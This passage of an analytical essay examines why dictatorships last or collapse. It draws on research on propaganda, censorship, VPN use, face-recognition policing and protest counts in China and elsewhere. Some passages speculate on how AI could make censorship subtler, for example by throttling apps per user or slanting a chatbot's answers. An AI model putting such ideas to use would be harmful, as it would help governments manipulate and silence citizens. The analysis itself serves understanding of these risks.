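North Korea's enforcers have stayed loyal partly because the government rewards them and partly because it watches them. Senior officials live far better than everyone else as long as the Kims remain in power, and several security agencies report on one another. In 2013 Kim Jong Un ordered the execution of his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, one of the country's most powerful men. Chinese food and fuel sustained the country, and nuclear weapons now deter an invasion.

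North Korea also only partly fits the idea that revolution makes governments durable. Levitsky and Way do not include it among their 20 cases, and its first leaders came to power under Soviet occupation. But it went through a devastating war within five years of its founding and developed much the same strengths as the revolutionary governments: a united elite, loyal enforcers and no independent organisations.

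The system uses very little AI, so very durable control is possible without it. But the system requires enormous human labour and keeps the country poor. Few other rulers have been willing to seal their country off so completely, and many couldn't have done so. AI could matter most by making similar control possible for a government that wants to keep its trade, tourists and internet.

### Bangladesh and Syria in 2024

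By July 2024, Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for more than 15 years, through elections that became less and less fair. That month, students began protesting against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. Her government shut down the internet, imposed a curfew and sent in armed police. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August. The killings turned the protests against the quota into a movement to remove her.

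On the evening of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his officers, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The next day huge crowds marched on the capital, and Hasina fled to India. She might have stayed in power longer, with many more people killed, if the soldiers had been willing to shoot. But the generals would have had no reason to abandon her without the crowds.

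Something similar happened in Madagascar in October 2025, when President Andry Rajoelina fled after an elite army unit sided with youth-led protests.

The outcome in Syria depended more on the enforcers and less on the crowds. Bashar al-Assad faced a mass uprising in 2011 and responded with his army, which suffered many desertions but held together with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and later Russia. Political scientists expected him to lose. Geddes and colleagues described the regime in 2014 as "falling as we write", but it lasted another ten years.

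The Assad family ruled Syria for 54 years, with some of the most feared secret police in the Middle East. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west, and they took Aleppo within days. Bashar al-Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise for his soldiers on 4 December, but many of them had been living on a few dollars a month and were no longer willing to die for him. Units abandoned their posts and left their uniforms in the road. Assad's allies could do little to help, because Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. On 8 December the rebels entered Damascus, and Assad fled to Moscow.

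No mass protest preceded the collapse of Assad's government. Resentment mattered because the soldiers, who were as poor as everyone else, shared it. Drones, which need no wages, might have kept fighting, but Assad was short of the fuel, spare parts and operators they would have needed.

### Whether the next such government must fall

Many coercive governments have not fallen, which weakens the argument that the next one will fall because every earlier one did. Of the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, Geddes and colleagues count five whose governments were still in power when they wrote. Nine of Levitsky and Way's 20 revolutionary governments were still in place in 2022. Nobody knows how long these will last, so any average lifespan based only on governments that have ended is too low.

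The longest-lived revolutionary government on that list, Mexico's, lasted 85 years, but this is not an upper limit. China's has lasted 77 years, since 1949, and is still in power. The usual datasets also begin too late to include some of the most durable governments, such as the Tokugawa shogunate, which controlled Japan from 1603 to 1868 with swords, hostages and neighbourhood groups whose members were held responsible for one another's crimes.

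The argument also treats every fall as a victory for the public, although insiders caused most of them and often kept the system going.

The history of fallen governments is a poor guide to how long a government with automated enforcement would last, mainly because those governments all depended on people who could stop obeying. No one has yet governed with automated enforcement, but a ruler who did would not have that weakness.

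The opposite argument, that the next such government will last because protest has stopped working and AI will remove whatever danger remains, relies on evidence from a short period. Rudolfsen and Dahl note that nobody in the 1970s could easily have foreseen the democratic wave of the 1980s, and their data stop in 2019. Since then, protesters have helped drive out Hasina, and nearly two years of student-led protests in Serbia ended in an election that removed Aleksandar Vučić. A few victories don't prove that protest is becoming more effective again, but it would be rash to assume that its decline is permanent.

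A government's apparent strength is weak evidence of how long it will last, either. Chenoweth notes that observers considered Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan immovable until a protest movement helped bring it down in 2019, and then said it had been weak all along. People also misjudged Assad's government in Syria, which looked finished in 2014 but lasted until 2024, a year after it had looked secure.

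Even revolutionary governments, the most durable kind, have fallen fairly often. At the 1.1 per cent annual risk of collapse implied by Levitsky and Way's figures, about a third of them would last a century. If AI halved that risk, a little more than half would. That would be an alarming change, but far from permanent control.

AI's effect on how long a ruler stayed in power would depend on which threats it removed. Suppose a dictator has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, divided among the causes in the same proportions as in Svolik's count. He would last ten years on average. AI that prevented every uprising and all public pressure to democratise would lower the yearly risk to about 8 per cent and give him two or three more years. If it also prevented every coup, only assassins and foreign armies would remain. The risk would fall to about 1.2 per cent, and he would last 84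 years on average. These causes overlap. A large protest can persuade generals to act, so silencing the public might also prevent some coups. But a dictator who used AI only to watch the public would still face the threat of a coup, which is how most of the dictators in Svolik's count lost power.

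## What propaganda and censorship achieved before AI, and when they backfired

Governments used propaganda and censorship to manage public resentment long before AI. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on the effects, reports that studies have found almost every possible result, including fear, indifference and backlash. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, because propaganda can change either people's beliefs or their behavior without changing the other.

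### Radio in Nazi Germany

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested such claims by comparing places with strong and weak radio signals. They estimated each place's signal strength from the terrain and the location and power of the transmitters. They also checked that signal strength did not predict how places had voted before radio carried political news.

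Until 1929, German radio offered mostly music, lectures and other non-political programmes. The democratic government then added political news that favoured its own side, and it kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda.

Radio reduced the Nazi vote when broadcasts were against the party and increased it when they were in its favour. The Nazis won about 18 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won about 22 per cent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9 per cent, about 2.9 points more than they would have won without those broadcasts. They had already won 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when broadcasts were still against them, so Goebbels was exaggerating radio's part in their rise.

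Elections after March 1933 are poor evidence of what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues looked at voluntary acts. They counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the Jews whom the authorities deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. A city with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities) had 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters.

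These average effects were reversed in German cities that had a Jewish community during the Black Death of 1348–50 but did not massacre it. Antisemitism seems to have stayed weaker there for centuries than in cities where people had massacred their Jewish neighbours. In these less antisemitic cities, a stronger signal went with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the government, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

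The broadcasts must have changed at least some listeners' opinions, for better or worse, because denunciations fell in some cities. Letting antisemites know that the government approved might have encouraged denunciations, but it would not explain the declines.

This is strong evidence that propaganda can backfire, but it did not endanger Hitler when it did. The broadcasts left the police with fewer informers in some cities and more elsewhere. The people repelled by the propaganda did not rebel, and the war ended the regime.

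### What children learned at school

Schooling may have changed beliefs for longer than radio did. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans in 264 towns and cities about their attitudes to Jews. It counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

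Half a century after the Nazi government fell, Germans born in the 1930s were still more likely to be committed antisemites than people born just before or just after them. The rate was 3.6 per cent among other Germans and 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, who were at most 15 when the government fell. The difference was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth found little sign that access to radio or cinema explained it, so they think schools probably mattered most.

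People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat as children, which could have affected their views. But those experiences don't easily explain why antisemites in this group were most common in places that had voted for antisemitic parties a generation earlier. The Nazis were teaching a prejudice that many parents already held, so the study doesn't show that schools can instil any belief.

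China's government tried something less extreme between 2004 and 2010, when it introduced new high-school politics textbooks, partly to improve students' opinion of its institutions. Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to students who were just starting high school, so two students from the same province, one year apart, could have read different books.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared neighbouring year groups from provinces where only the younger group had used new textbooks, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched, to exclude changes that affected students across China. Students who had read the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic and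 were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which is small for any one person but useful to a government that teaches millions.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people not already holding a view who came to hold it. The median rate across all the attitudes in the study was 8 per cent. At that rate, if 50 students in a class of 100 already trusted the local police, the book would persuade four of the other 50.

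The students' trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, and those who had become more sceptical of markets also made fewer risky investments, which suggests they were not simply giving safe answers. The comparison probably understates how much schools can influence students, because the older students had also read government propaganda, in an earlier edition.

Some of the lessons failed. The books were supposed to make students care more about the environment, but if anything students came to care slightly less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. The books also had no clear effect on political activity, though undergraduates in Beijing had few opportunities for any.

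### Propaganda that few people believe

Much propaganda is too crude to convince anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that governments pay for it anyway because it signals their strength. Only a strong government can put the same slogan on every wall and make every student memorise it, so even people who find the slogan ridiculous can see that the government is strong.

Suppose people think their government is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong government has a 90 per cent chance of managing to cover the country with slogans, while a weak one has a 30 per cent chance. Someone who sees slogans everywhere should then raise her estimate of the chance that the government is strong from 50 to 75 per cent, even if she doesn't believe the slogans.

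Huang's survey of Chinese students, published in 2015, fits this account. Students who knew the official messages better were not more satisfied with the political system, but they were more likely to think the government could keep order and less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't rule out that cautious students paid more attention to the messages. In experiments published in 2018, Huang therefore randomly chose who saw heavy-handed propaganda. It worsened people's opinion of the government and still made them less willing to protest.

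A government can therefore keep control of people it fails to persuade. Talgatova describes a newer study, by Trinh and Truong, in which propaganda against protests discouraged people from joining, mainly by convincing them that protest was too dangerous. It did not make them dislike the protesters.

But propaganda that frightens people also leaves them more hostile to the government, so in Kuran's model the government could collapse more suddenly if people stopped believing it was strong.

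Softer propaganda seems to avoid that drawback, but it also has limits. Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real propaganda videos with nationalist messages, including scenes from television dramas. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and some of the hostility lasted up to a week. They did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or make viewers less willing to protest.

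Talgatova reports a similar result from Deng, who found that propaganda about the failings of foreign democracies made Chinese people resent those countries but did little for their opinion of their own government. Deng found that dramas were more effective when they admitted a problem, such as corruption, and then showed the state solving it. Viewers who became absorbed in the story were more likely to accept its message that the government is strong and just. Such a drama may work better than a slogan because it starts from something viewers already know is true.

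### What censors remove

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after people wrote them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of the government but tended to remove posts about events that might bring crowds into the street, even when the writer supported the government. The researchers later tested this by submitting their own posts and tracking what happened to them.

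On this evidence, China's censors worried less about private hostility than about people acting on it together. But Talgatova cites later studies showing that the censors also remove posts that challenge the Communist Party's right to rule, whether or not those posts call for action. By one recent estimate, about 70 per cent of what they remove isn't political, and much of that is material they consider immoral or unhealthy.

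Roberts distinguishes three ways to censor. Fear means threatening people who write or read forbidden material. Friction means making information slow or difficult to reach, for example by hiding a search result or slowing down a website. Flooding means burying information under other material, such as celebrity gossip released on a sensitive anniversary.

Friction deters most people, though anyone determined enough can overcome it. Most people won't spend long looking for a particular piece of information, according to an account of Roberts's work by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports tools for evading censorship. A page that takes 40 seconds to load loses most of its readers without anyone being punished and becoming a martyr. Friction is also easy to mistake for a bad connection, so it provokes little resentment.

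China blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall. Users can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. In the 2010s VPNs ranged from free to $25 a month, but only about 3 per cent of China's internet users regularly paid for a way round the firewall.

### What happened when students got free access

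Few people used VPNs, possibly because of their price and inconvenience. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this explanation in an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. The researchers gave some of the students free tools for reaching the whole internet for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit blocked Western news sites.

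Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. Fear was probably not the main reason, because students who were encouraged to read the news kept reading it after the encouragement ended. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated how useful the news would be. By the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves.

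Reading foreign news taught students about events that Chinese media had censored, made them more pessimistic about the economy and reduced their trust in the government. More of them said they wanted China's institutions to change, and more planned to attend graduate school abroad. But they did not become more likely to protest.

The news did not spread far either. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model and concluded that censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. But if every student also received the encouragement, enough of them would read the news for nearly everyone to hear it.

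This experiment weakens the idea that people under censorship are eager for the truth and will rebel once they find it, but it could not test what happens when millions of people learn the same thing at once. A student who discovers a scandal alone does not know how many others know about it, and in Kuran's model that knowledge is what would lead her to protest. Her plan to emigrate might help the government by removing a critic, though in 1989 the departure of tens of thousands of East Germans helped set off the protests.

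### The Instagram block

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, possibly to keep pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland. The block gave millions of people a reason to get past the firewall.

The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked how Instagram users responded to the block by collecting posts geotagged in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, so about 53 per cent had kept posting. Since the firewall stopped anyone in mainland China from reaching Instagram directly, these users must have been using a VPN or something similar. One VPN app rose from 1,229th place to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight.

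When the Chinese government blocked Instagram, people who used a VPN to get around the block could also reach other blocked sites. The number of people in mainland China joining Twitter, which the government had blocked since 2009, rose more than sixfold that day. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes and seldom mentioned Hong Kong at first, but by their second day they were discussing its politics about as often as established users. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also gained readers, including those about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

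Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Total use of Instagram fell, so the block had not made it more attractive. People wanted to keep looking at their friends' photographs, and the tool they used to do so also gave them access to the rest of the internet. The block could therefore backfire even among people who felt no political resentment.

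This also explains the difference from the Beijing experiment. Chen and Yang's students had free tools but no particular reason to use them, whereas Instagram's users had a habit they wanted to keep. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, no good substitute exists and the government doesn't punish people for evading the block.

The block still partly worked, because it stopped nearly half of Instagram's users from posting at a tense moment. Over the following months VPNs became harder to use, perhaps because the government had noticed how many people had got them. Some of the political effect lasted, though no protest movement grew out of it. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of the people who had joined Twitter in the week after the block were discussing him there as would have been expected.

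### Nepal in September 2025

Nepal is the most dramatic recent case of a government falling after a social media ban. It shows how a ban can provoke people, but it is weaker evidence of how long a dictatorship would survive one, because Nepal was a democracy, though a badly governed one.

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because their owners had not registered under new rules. Many small businesses sold goods through these apps, and many families used them to talk to relatives working abroad. On 8 September thousands of young people demonstrated in Kathmandu, and some tried to enter the parliament compound. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day.

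The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew. The next day crowds set fire to parliament and the homes of leading politicians, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army took charge of security, and on 12 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The protesters had bigger complaints than the ban. Roughly one young Nepali in five was unemployed, thousands of people left every week to work abroad, and the same few ageing politicians had taken turns as prime minister for years. Before the ban, young people were already sharing pictures of politicians' children with luxury cars and designer clothes, and contrasting them with how ordinary Nepalis lived. The protesters' demands were about corruption as much as censorship.

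The most likely explanation is that corruption and unemployment caused most of the anger, the ban determined when people acted on it, and the police shootings turned a demonstration into an uprising. If the ban had been the main grievance, lifting it should have calmed people, but the protests grew much larger after the police had killed protesters. A similar ban in a country with honest politicians and plenty of jobs might have led only to complaints and VPN downloads.

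The ban was a particularly effective trigger because it affected millions of people at once. Someone who has paid a bribe doesn't know how many others are angry about bribery, but when WhatsApp stops working everywhere, each user knows that the others have lost it too. The ban also failed to stop people from organising, because TikTok had registered with the government and stayed available, and people could reach other platforms through VPNs.

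### When manipulation rebounds, and whether AI could prevent it

These cases suggest that propaganda and censorship are likely to backfire when people notice the manipulation, when their beliefs are already hostile to the message, when a habit is suddenly interrupted, or when the message contradicts what people can see for themselves. None of these conditions is enough to bring down a government, and AI could probably weaken some of them more than others.

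AI could help censors most by making sudden interruptions gradual. China's government slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave people time to switch to Chinese alternatives. Software could do this separately for each user, making a foreign app a little slower every week and recommending a domestic one whenever the user gave up. This would help less in an emergency, such as when a government wants to stop pictures of a massacre from spreading that night, because it wouldn't have time to move people off the app gradually.

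Hostile beliefs are a problem for a broadcaster because everyone hears the same message. The same Nazi radio broadcasts increased support for the Nazis in some cities and reduced it in others. A government that could identify hostile people could exclude them or send them a milder message. Gitmez and Sonin's finding that a ruler gains nothing by tailoring propaganda may therefore not apply where people have little choice of sources, as in Nazi Germany.

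However, tailoring messages to different people can make propaganda less effective. Talgatova cites research by Alyukov suggesting that people find a claim more convincing when television and the internet both repeat it. A government that tells a nationalist one thing and his liberal sister another loses that advantage, and the two may discover that they were told different things.

Talgatova points out that people can't work around censorship unless they know about it, which may be why Chinese censors also remove complaints about censorship. AI could make manipulation harder to notice by showing a post only to its author's close friends, or by slanting a few of a chatbot's answers. People who didn't notice the manipulation also wouldn't feel reactance, the urge to resist attempts to limit their freedom.

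But a ruler can't conceal propaganda and also use it to show his strength. If Huang is right, crude slogans discourage protest because everybody can see them. AI might also weaken this signal by making propaganda easier to produce. In the earlier example, seeing slogans everywhere raised a woman's estimate of the chance that the government was strong from 50 to 75 per cent, because a weak government would probably have failed to produce them. If AI enabled a weak government to fill every screen as easily as a strong one, she would learn nothing about the government's strength from the slogans. A ruler would then have to show his strength in some way that weak governments still found difficult, such as parades or arrests.

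AI would have the most trouble making propaganda work when it contradicts what people experience. Talgatova concludes that propaganda works best in quiet times and becomes less effective when the economy shrinks, disease spreads or people see the police beating their neighbours. Changing the official story during a crisis can make things worse, since Yang and Zhu found that trust fell when people saw conflicting propaganda. AI could keep thousands of outlets consistent with one another, but people would still see that the shops were empty.

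Even when people can see that shops are empty, a government can influence whom they blame. Rozenas and Stukal, whose work Talgatova also reviews, found that during economic downturns the Russian government increasingly blamed outside forces, especially Western countries. It could therefore try to deflect blame without having to persuade Russians that they were prosperous.

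## AI surveillance in use and its effect on protest

Chinese police have been buying face-recognition systems for more than a decade, long enough for researchers to measure their effect on protest. The best evidence suggests that these systems reduce local unrest, but people in China, Iran and India have still protested in large numbers under heavy surveillance.

### Face recognition and local unrest in China

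In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether face recognition helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether buying it for that purpose helps China's AI companies. They counted 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. They defined unrest broadly. Judging by the local averages, only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as boycott threats.

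The police tended to buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district that usually contains a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

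This buying pattern makes it hard to tell whether the technology prevents unrest. If police buy AI where they expect unrest, the places with the most AI may also have the most unrest, even if AI prevents much of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a cause of unrest unrelated to the police.

Bad weather can keep protesters at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that people protest about. The researchers took 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone was a poor predictor, because on most days nobody was planning a protest, but it predicted much better on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers scored how favourable each quarter's weather had been to unrest in each prefecture, and could then test whether the same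 weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

The weather had less effect on unrest where the police had bought more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in the weather score was associated with a 0.92-standard-deviation rise in unrest. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the same rise in the score was associated with only a 0.69-standard-deviation rise in unrest, a quarter less. A similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

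The fall of a quarter was in the extra unrest that came with favourable weather, not in total unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more AI had almost as much unrest as the others, though this comparison is again skewed because the police buy AI where they expect trouble. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, since its 95 per cent margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half.

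The police chose where to buy AI, so something else that came with those purchases could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues tested several possibilities. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that the result simply reflects better-run cities buying more technology. Earlier unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders did not explain the result either. A city that bought face recognition might also have started suppressing local news, which would have kept unrest out of the GDELT data. But Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

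The purchases also helped the industry. A company that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of about 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring in money and may also give companies access to data they can reuse. One contract was for a system covering at least 30 million people. Companies without such contracts did not seem to lose business.

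Economists have often expected dictatorships to stifle innovation, and Caplan argued that totalitarian states that cut themselves off would fall behind their rivals. If repression gives the AI industry customers and data, a government could tighten its control without stifling innovation or falling behind. However, the study counted new releases and major upgrades, most of which were modest improvements.

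The data end in 2020, before police could use large language models, and they track local unrest over three-month periods. Software that helps police stop forty unpaid builders from gathering might do little against protests in twenty cities on the same weekend. Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

### The people behind the cameras

Newer research also suggests that cameras need software to have much effect on protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs of China, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres. Some protesters appeared to have moved a few hundred metres away, however, and cities with more cameras did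 not reliably have fewer protests overall. Cities whose police had bought face recognition did have fewer, especially where cameras were also dense. This is probably because face recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows, whereas cameras alone mainly lead people to protest elsewhere. The face recognition finding is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the result in *AI-tocracy*.

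In China, grid workers are often the ones who act on surveillance findings. These local employees each watch over a small area, visit households and mediate disputes. They are often poorly motivated and may claim to have made patrols they skipped. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on how cities monitor them. Grid workers now carry smartphones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang and his team found that protests decreased in cities that introduced this monitoring, separately from any effect of watching the public.

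Such monitoring can make enforcers more obedient without replacing them. An employee who skips patrols out of laziness, or warns a neighbour that the police are coming, is now more likely to be caught. But it is unclear whether monitoring that catches everyday shirking would also stop a mutiny, because a policeman who refuses to shoot at a crowd usually does so openly, and his superiors would know without GPS tracking.

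The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's political control relies less on face recognition and GPS than on the many people who work for its surveillance system (interviewed in Cheung, 2024). If he is right, some of the effects researchers attribute to AI may depend on police and grid workers whom other countries lack.

The effect of surveillance on ordinary people may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. Surveillance made people more likely to comply with everyday rules, partly because they began to watch one another. The effect weakened as people got used to the surveillance and learned the actual risk of breaking the rules.

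### Arresting opponents instead of buying support

Surveillance can change how a government treats everyone, including people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy. Because he doesn't know whom to arrest, he spends money on clinics, pensions and farm support for everybody. This doesn't win over the determined opponents, but it keeps the mildly unhappy from joining them. If surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, he can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

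Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its early tools included population databases, internet monitoring, and identity checks at hotels and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Compared with counties in the later prefectures, those in the early ones increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by an extra 3.6 to 11.6 per cent, depending on the statistical method, while their welfare spending grew more slowly.

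A later stage added networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other places, which nearly doubled the usual rate but added only about 60 detentions a year across all the pilot areas. The pilot counties also had about 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had.

By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may have acquired similar cameras by then. The findings on welfare are less certain than those on arrests, because places that finished a police project early may already have had officials who cared more about policing. Xu's statistical adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it.

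If Xu is right, surveillance could increase private resentment while making it more dangerous to express. People would get less from the government, and those best able to organise a protest would be in prison. In Kuran's model, this would leave the government more stable from day to day but more exposed to a sudden collapse if the surveillance failed. But Xu also argues that a government that prevents protests relies less on soldiers to crush them, which would lower the risk of a military coup. Since coups have removed far more dictators than uprisings, this could matter more than the extra resentment, though Xu did not test it.

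### Health codes and the Henan depositors

During the covid pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter shops, stations and offices. A green code let them in, while a red one usually meant quarantine. Liu's *Digital Governance, Dataveillance, and Participatory Panopticon* finds that surveillance in these years came to rely more on data than on cameras, involved the public more, and focused more on preventing events than on explaining them afterwards.

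The codes also let an official confine a man to his home by changing a colour in a database, without sending anyone to arrest him. Guards and shopkeepers who knew nothing about his case would then turn him away because they thought they were protecting public health.

Officials in Henan province misused this power in 2022. Several rural banks there had frozen their customers' savings in April, and depositors from across China planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, the codes of many who had travelled there or registered for the trip turned red, although they had no known contact with covid. An official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, and the authorities disciplined five officials.

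The red codes delayed the protest but did not stop it. On 10 July more than a thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank. Men in plain clothes attacked them and dragged many away while uniformed police stood by. The next day the authorities announced that they would begin repaying customers, starting with the smallest accounts.

The targeting in this case was accurate, since the officials knew exactly who the depositors were. The scheme failed because the victims could compare their phones and see that only depositors' codes had turned red. It caused a national scandal because hundreds of millions of people depended on the same codes and could imagine officials doing this to them. Everyone could also see the men who beat the depositors, but those men did clear the street.

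### The White Paper protests

The protests against China's covid lockdowns later that year were much larger, and they happened in one of the world's most heavily surveilled countries. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had stopped the victims from escaping, though officials denied it. Over the next few days people held vigils and demonstrations in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. In Shanghai some protesters called for Xi Jinping to step down.

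Carrozza and colleagues point out that protests against the lockdowns had been growing around the country for months, despite heavy censorship. The movement was named after the blank sheets of paper that protesters held, which had no words for software to detect but whose meaning people understood. The lockdowns had also given people in many cities the same grievance at the same time, so strangers could act together without an organiser whom the police might have arrested beforehand.

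Surveillance was much more useful to the police after the protests. Within days, officers were calling people in Beijing to ask where they had been, apparently because their phones had connected to masts near a protest. Police in several cities stopped passers-by and searched their phones for foreign apps. In December they began arresting participants more quietly. One was Cao Zhixin, a young book editor, who had recorded a video asking the public not to let her and her friends disappear. She was released on bail the following April. Human rights groups believe police detained more than a hundred people, though nobody has a full count.

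No comparable national movement has followed the White Paper protests. The arrests may have frightened people, but the government had also ended most of the restrictions that prompted the protests, so it is impossible to say how much surveillance contributed. The police are still interested in the movement. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that officers questioned the filmmaker Zhou Zijie about footage he had shot of White Paper protests by Chinese people abroad. He released his documentary in November 2026, four years after the protests.

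### Counting protests in a censored country

If surveillance were making protest impossible in China, the number of protests should be falling. The best-known recent count is *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) by Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. Its researchers collect cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, with help from machine learning. They recorded 948 protests and other acts of dissent from July to September 2026, a third fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to 吳's *中國「異見」遍地開花* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. They have recorded 16,845 since June 2022.

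The decline followed a sharp rise. The Monitor recorded more than 5,000 cases in 2025. Tibetan Review's *Far more protests taking place in China than reported* (2026) cites an analysis for Sky News that found the total for the first 11 months was 48 per cent higher than a year earlier. The actual number of protests may not have moved in the same direction as the recorded number in either period.

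In February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media companies to remove or hide posts that stir up "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that from March to June there were half as many posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as before the campaign. From April to June the Monitor recorded 846 cases, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. If recorded cases fell in proportion to the Douyin posts, the Monitor would have found about 1,700 without the campaign, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 in the same months of 2025. Recorded cases don't track posts that closely, because one protest can produce many posts and the researchers have other sources, but censorship could plausibly account for the whole decline.

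The researchers also have to collect posts before censors delete them. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025, two-thirds had already disappeared. 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026), from a Taiwanese news group, gives the Monitor's own estimate that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year. At that rate, the Monitor finds about one in twenty. If there had been 100,000 protests in both 2024 and 2025, finding 3.4 per cent of them in the first year and 5 per cent in the second would have raised the Monitor's count by nearly half. Better software for collecting posts could produce such a rise.

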